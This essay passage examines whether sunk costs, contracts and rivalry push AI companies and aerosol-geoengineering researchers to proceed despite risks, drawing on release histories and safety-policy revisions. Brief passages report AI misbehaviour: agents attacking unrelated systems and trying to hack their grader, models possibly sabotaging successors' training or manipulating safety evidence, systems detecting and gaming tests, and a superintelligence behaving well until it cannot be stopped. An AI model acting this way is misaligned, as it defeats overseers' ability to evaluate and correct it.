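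To find out whether research makes people more willing to use SAI, someone would need to compare places where research increased for reasons unrelated to the climate with places where it didn't. Parker's charity, the Degrees Initiative, has supported researchers in 27 developing countries, according to SRM360. Suppose it ranked applications and funded those above a cut-off. The teams just above and just below the cut-off would be similar and would experience the same warming. If scientists and officials around the teams that narrowly won funding later became more willing to use SAI than those around the teams that narrowly missed it, the research would probably be the cause.

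They might have become more willing because the results were good, however, and that would be no cause for alarm. The more telling observation would be how people respond to a bad result. Suppose an outdoor experiment found that SAI would do much more damage to the ozone layer than expected, and somebody had asked two groups of scientists, before and after, whether to continue to the next phase. These figures are invented:

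| Share in favour of continuing | Before | After, without momentum | After, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists with no stake in SAI | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Scientists whose jobs depend on it | 70% | 40% | 65% |

Warming is the same for both groups, so it can't explain why one would react so much less. The gap between them before the experiment is weak evidence of momentum, because hopeful people are more likely to choose the field. A difference in how far the two groups' views shifted would be stronger evidence, though the specialists might have shifted less because they found a flaw in the experiment. These explanations would be easier to tell apart if the specialists had written down, before the first release, which results would make them recommend stopping.

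## Artificial intelligence: from trained model to release

Hardly anyone has tried SAI outdoors, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. The slippery-slope argument is therefore narrower for AI. It concerns whether a company that has paid to train a powerful model will release it despite strong reasons not to.

### Risks before release

A company first trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Staff then test it and often use it to write code and run experiments before outsiders can buy access. Training is development, but heavy internal use can already count as deployment because some of the risks are present by then.

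*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the risk that a model its developer relies on heavily could sabotage the training of its successors or manipulate the evidence about their safety. Thieves could also steal a model's weights as soon as they exist.

Some AI failures have already happened without involving a customer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the grader scoring it. Agents are usually graded during training or testing, so a check just before release would come too late to prevent this kind of failure.

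### Contracts, shares and open models

Anthropic has sunk little money compared with what it has promised to spend. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz about the company's October filing for its stock-market listing, reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. By early November it had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, although revenue was growing fast.

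A contract that a company can't cancel affects its decisions much as a sunk cost does. Suppose a company must pay $10 billion for computers whatever happens, and that releasing a model would bring in $6 billion at an extra cost of $1 billion. The company would lose $10 billion if it withheld the model but only $5 billion if it released it. If the release also did $8 billion of harm to other people, it would be unjustified but still attractive to the company.

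These contracts are less restrictive than the Concorde treaty, which committed Britain to one particular aircraft. An AI company could use the same computers to sell an older model or run safety tests, or might be able to rent them out. The company is under pressure to sell something because of the contracts, but not necessarily the model that worries people.

Employees who own shares have a personal financial interest in release. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion in shares at a company valuation of $500 billion. Two years earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, while a similar sale was pending. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Many admired Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly, so money may not have been decisive, but the episode showed how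 much power a united staff can have over a board.

Anthropic has tried to give some power to people who don't stand to profit. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees can elect a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

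Competition limits how much a company can achieve by withholding a model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open model's score. As of 3 December, the lag was 93 days for the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

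The lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. Raschka puts Llama 3.1, an open model from July 2024, only 71 days behind. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged that with the same model, open developers had only just caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more than a year old. In October Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so an unreleased capability could stay rare for longer than three months. Still, a company that expects a free equivalent soon has good reason to sell now.

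### GPT-2 and LaMDA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a small version. The company feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI looked for evidence during the delay and acted on it, as a good stage gate requires. But two computer science graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of computing, so withholding the original would have achieved little by November, whatever OpenAI found. GPT-2 also proved too weak to do much harm. We therefore can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have withheld a model that turned out to be dangerous.

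Google announced LaMDA, a model trained for conversation, in May 2021 and gave the public only limited demonstrations. Two of its developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted a wider release and left to found a chatbot company. Google's managers worried about bias, false statements and the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. In March, Google opened Bard, a chatbot based on a version of LaMDA, to the public.

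Google's release of LaMDA as the chatbot Bard is good evidence that rivalry can override caution. Google still had not solved the problem of false statements, since Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in its launch advertisement. The biggest change was that a rival had a popular product. But Google had also seen millions of people use ChatGPT despite its mistakes, with harm that seemed tolerable. Google may have been too cautious before ChatGPT, rather than too reckless afterwards.

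### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a clearer danger in April 2026, when it said that Claude Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI later concluded that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

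| Model | Why the company held it back | Time before wider release | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fake news, spam, impersonation | 9 months | No strong evidence of misuse, and others had copied it |
| LaMDA | Bias, false statements, reputation | 22 months | ChatGPT was a success |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | 2 months, for a model of the same class | New safeguards |

A critic can attribute the June release to commercial pressure. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a hostile blog post, points out that Anthropic raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's and filed to go public around this time. A defender can answer that the delay gave the selected organisations a head start and gave engineers time to build safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of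 its commercial lead for its mission.

The date fits both accounts, because the company could have been ready in June whether it was under pressure or waiting for its safeguards. Internal records might show which account is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in April testers could get the model to help with a serious attack in 40 out of 100 attempts, and managers set a written limit of 5 for any general release. If the figure had fallen to 2 by June, the delay had worked. If it was still 20, and managers had raised the limit after a rival's launch, they had given way to pressure. It would also help to know how many flaws the selected organisations had fixed by then, and whether anybody had said in advance which result would keep such a model off the market.

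### Systems that stayed unreleased

Some companies have built voice-cloning systems but not sold them. Meta described Voicebox in 2023 but withheld it because of the risk of misuse. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had no plans to put its VALL-E 2 system into a product. OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March 2024, and a year later only selected partners could use it. Start-ups such as ElevenLabs were selling voice cloning throughout this period. As with face search, the larger companies' restraint mainly affected who sold the technology.

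Companies also hold back safety features, so an unreleased feature is not always a sign of caution. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a tool that invisibly marked ChatGPT's text so that a detector could recognise it 99.9% of the time. Staff had debated the project for about two years, and the tool had been ready for release for about one. In a survey, nearly a third of users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had such a feature and a rival didn't. OpenAI also worried that people could get round the tool and that it might harm those who write in a second language.

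### Safety policies and their revisions

Since 2023 the leading companies have published policies that work somewhat like stage gates, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment covered development as well as release. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set conditions even for storing a model.

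Anthropic has revised the policy many times. These are some of the changes that made it less likely to stop the company:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to operate and spread autonomously leads to more tests, instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards |
| May 2025 | Security rules for the next level of models no longer cover sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Firm commitments to delay depend on what competitors do |
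| July 2026 | The threshold for automated research requires overall progress to speed up, not just a large contribution from AI |

Under the last change, the threshold would not be met if progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old rate and AI tools brought it back to that rate, even though AI would be doing a great deal of the work. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Other revisions made the policy stricter. The company added thresholds in March 2025, and in April 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews of its risk reports.

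The February change matters most. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Any company can make this argument. If five companies each add two percentage points to the chance of a disaster, each can truthfully say that if it alone stopped, eight of the ten points would remain.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the threshold for automated research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to release would be strongest. In other cases, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

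Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A critic replied in the comments that employees had repeatedly described the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

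OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before the company releases models with "high" capability and while it develops those with "critical" capability. But OpenAI may relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

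No company is publicly known to have abandoned a finished model because it crossed one of these thresholds, but the thresholds have changed how companies release models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Eight days earlier, it had changed the matching security rules so that they no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the model's restrictions, not from the few employees who might be able to steal it. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet shortly before the company had to apply it.

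The thresholds in Anthropic's current policy cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. None covers hacking, the reason Anthropic gave for restricting Mythos Preview. The company's best-known decision to withhold a model therefore seems to have come from managers' judgement rather than a threshold they had set in advance.

### The November threshold

Anthropic treats automated research as a threshold because AI that speeds up its own development could bring all the other dangers sooner. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI and likely to lead to further acceleration. For example, if developers normally triple both the amount of computing they use and the efficiency with which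 they use it each year, they make a ninefold annual gain. At double that rate, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

In August Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR, a non-profit evaluator that saw the private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 gives a gain of about 76 times instead of 81. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold, but the margin is so narrow that the conclusion depends heavily on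 who does the measuring.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The safety report for its newest model, dated the day before, said the model itself probably had not. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, though outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the first.

Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop any work. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reports for outside review. It promises to delay only in the two situations involving competitors. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, so Anthropic would struggle to show that it had a long lead.

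On 30 November Amodei announced a delay anyway. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives January as the earliest start. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. According to *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (Radar Digital, 2026), the company is also trying out a 14-day wait for research that expands AI capabilities, and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

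The delay counts against the strongest claims about momentum. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments slowed down without a law or a disaster to force it. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone. But the delay was only six weeks, and the company announced it 11 days after its listing had raised $81 billion, when that money was already safe. METR's other November report found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If a company normally starts training a new model every 26 weeks, waiting six more weeks each time would stretch the cycle to 32 weeks and reduce a doubled rate of progress to about 1.6 times the old rate. The delay would be better evidence of whether the company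 responds to reasons if Anthropic had said which test results would make it wait longer.

### Before training or before release

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which inventing a technology opens a door and people then decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects path dependence and lock-in to affect how AI spreads, but also expects people to organise against it. Anyone who wants to wait until release to decide whether to deploy a model is relying on people still having the choice Roland describes. However, an AI company can be using a model extensively before outsiders know it exists, because it may already be using it to build the next one.

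Some people therefore want to stop earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among those who signed it, but no leading company paused. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligent system built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that testing wouldn't reveal the danger because the system could behave well until nobody could stop it. If they are right, a check at release would come too late, as it would for mirror bacteria.

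A model must be trained before it can be released, so a pause in training that every developer observed would remove the risk from new models while it lasted. If only one company paused, the decision whether to train and release new models would mostly fall to the others, as the inevitability objection holds.

Altman argued in 2023 that society adapts better to gradual releases, and that real use reveals problems nobody would foresee in a laboratory. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that the risks depend largely on how people use a model, so policy should focus on use and on making society more resilient. Both arguments work best for harms that people can notice and repair, and are much weaker for a model that helps someone start a pandemic or for open weights that nobody can recall.

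Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He still rejects a full stop, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed his call to slow down, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. The argument for slowing down isn't wrong just because a leading company has a commercial interest in rules that hold its rivals back.

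A decision at release can draw on tests of the finished model, whereas a decision before training has to rely on forecasts. But those tests may become less reliable because, as Anthropic's policy warns, AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. The FDA doesn't have this problem with drugs. Rules on training are easier to enforce in one respect, because the largest models need big, expensive data centres, and bans are more likely to work when a technology depends on such facilities. But the rules would have to keep changing as developers learned to get the same abilities from less computing.

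Amodei's proposed legislation would block the training or release of models above certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match, and it would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, so they could see a model while only staff were using it. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Amodei says their job is to check that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents and help assess its models. This role gives them much better evidence than most outsiders have, but not the FDA's power to refuse approval.
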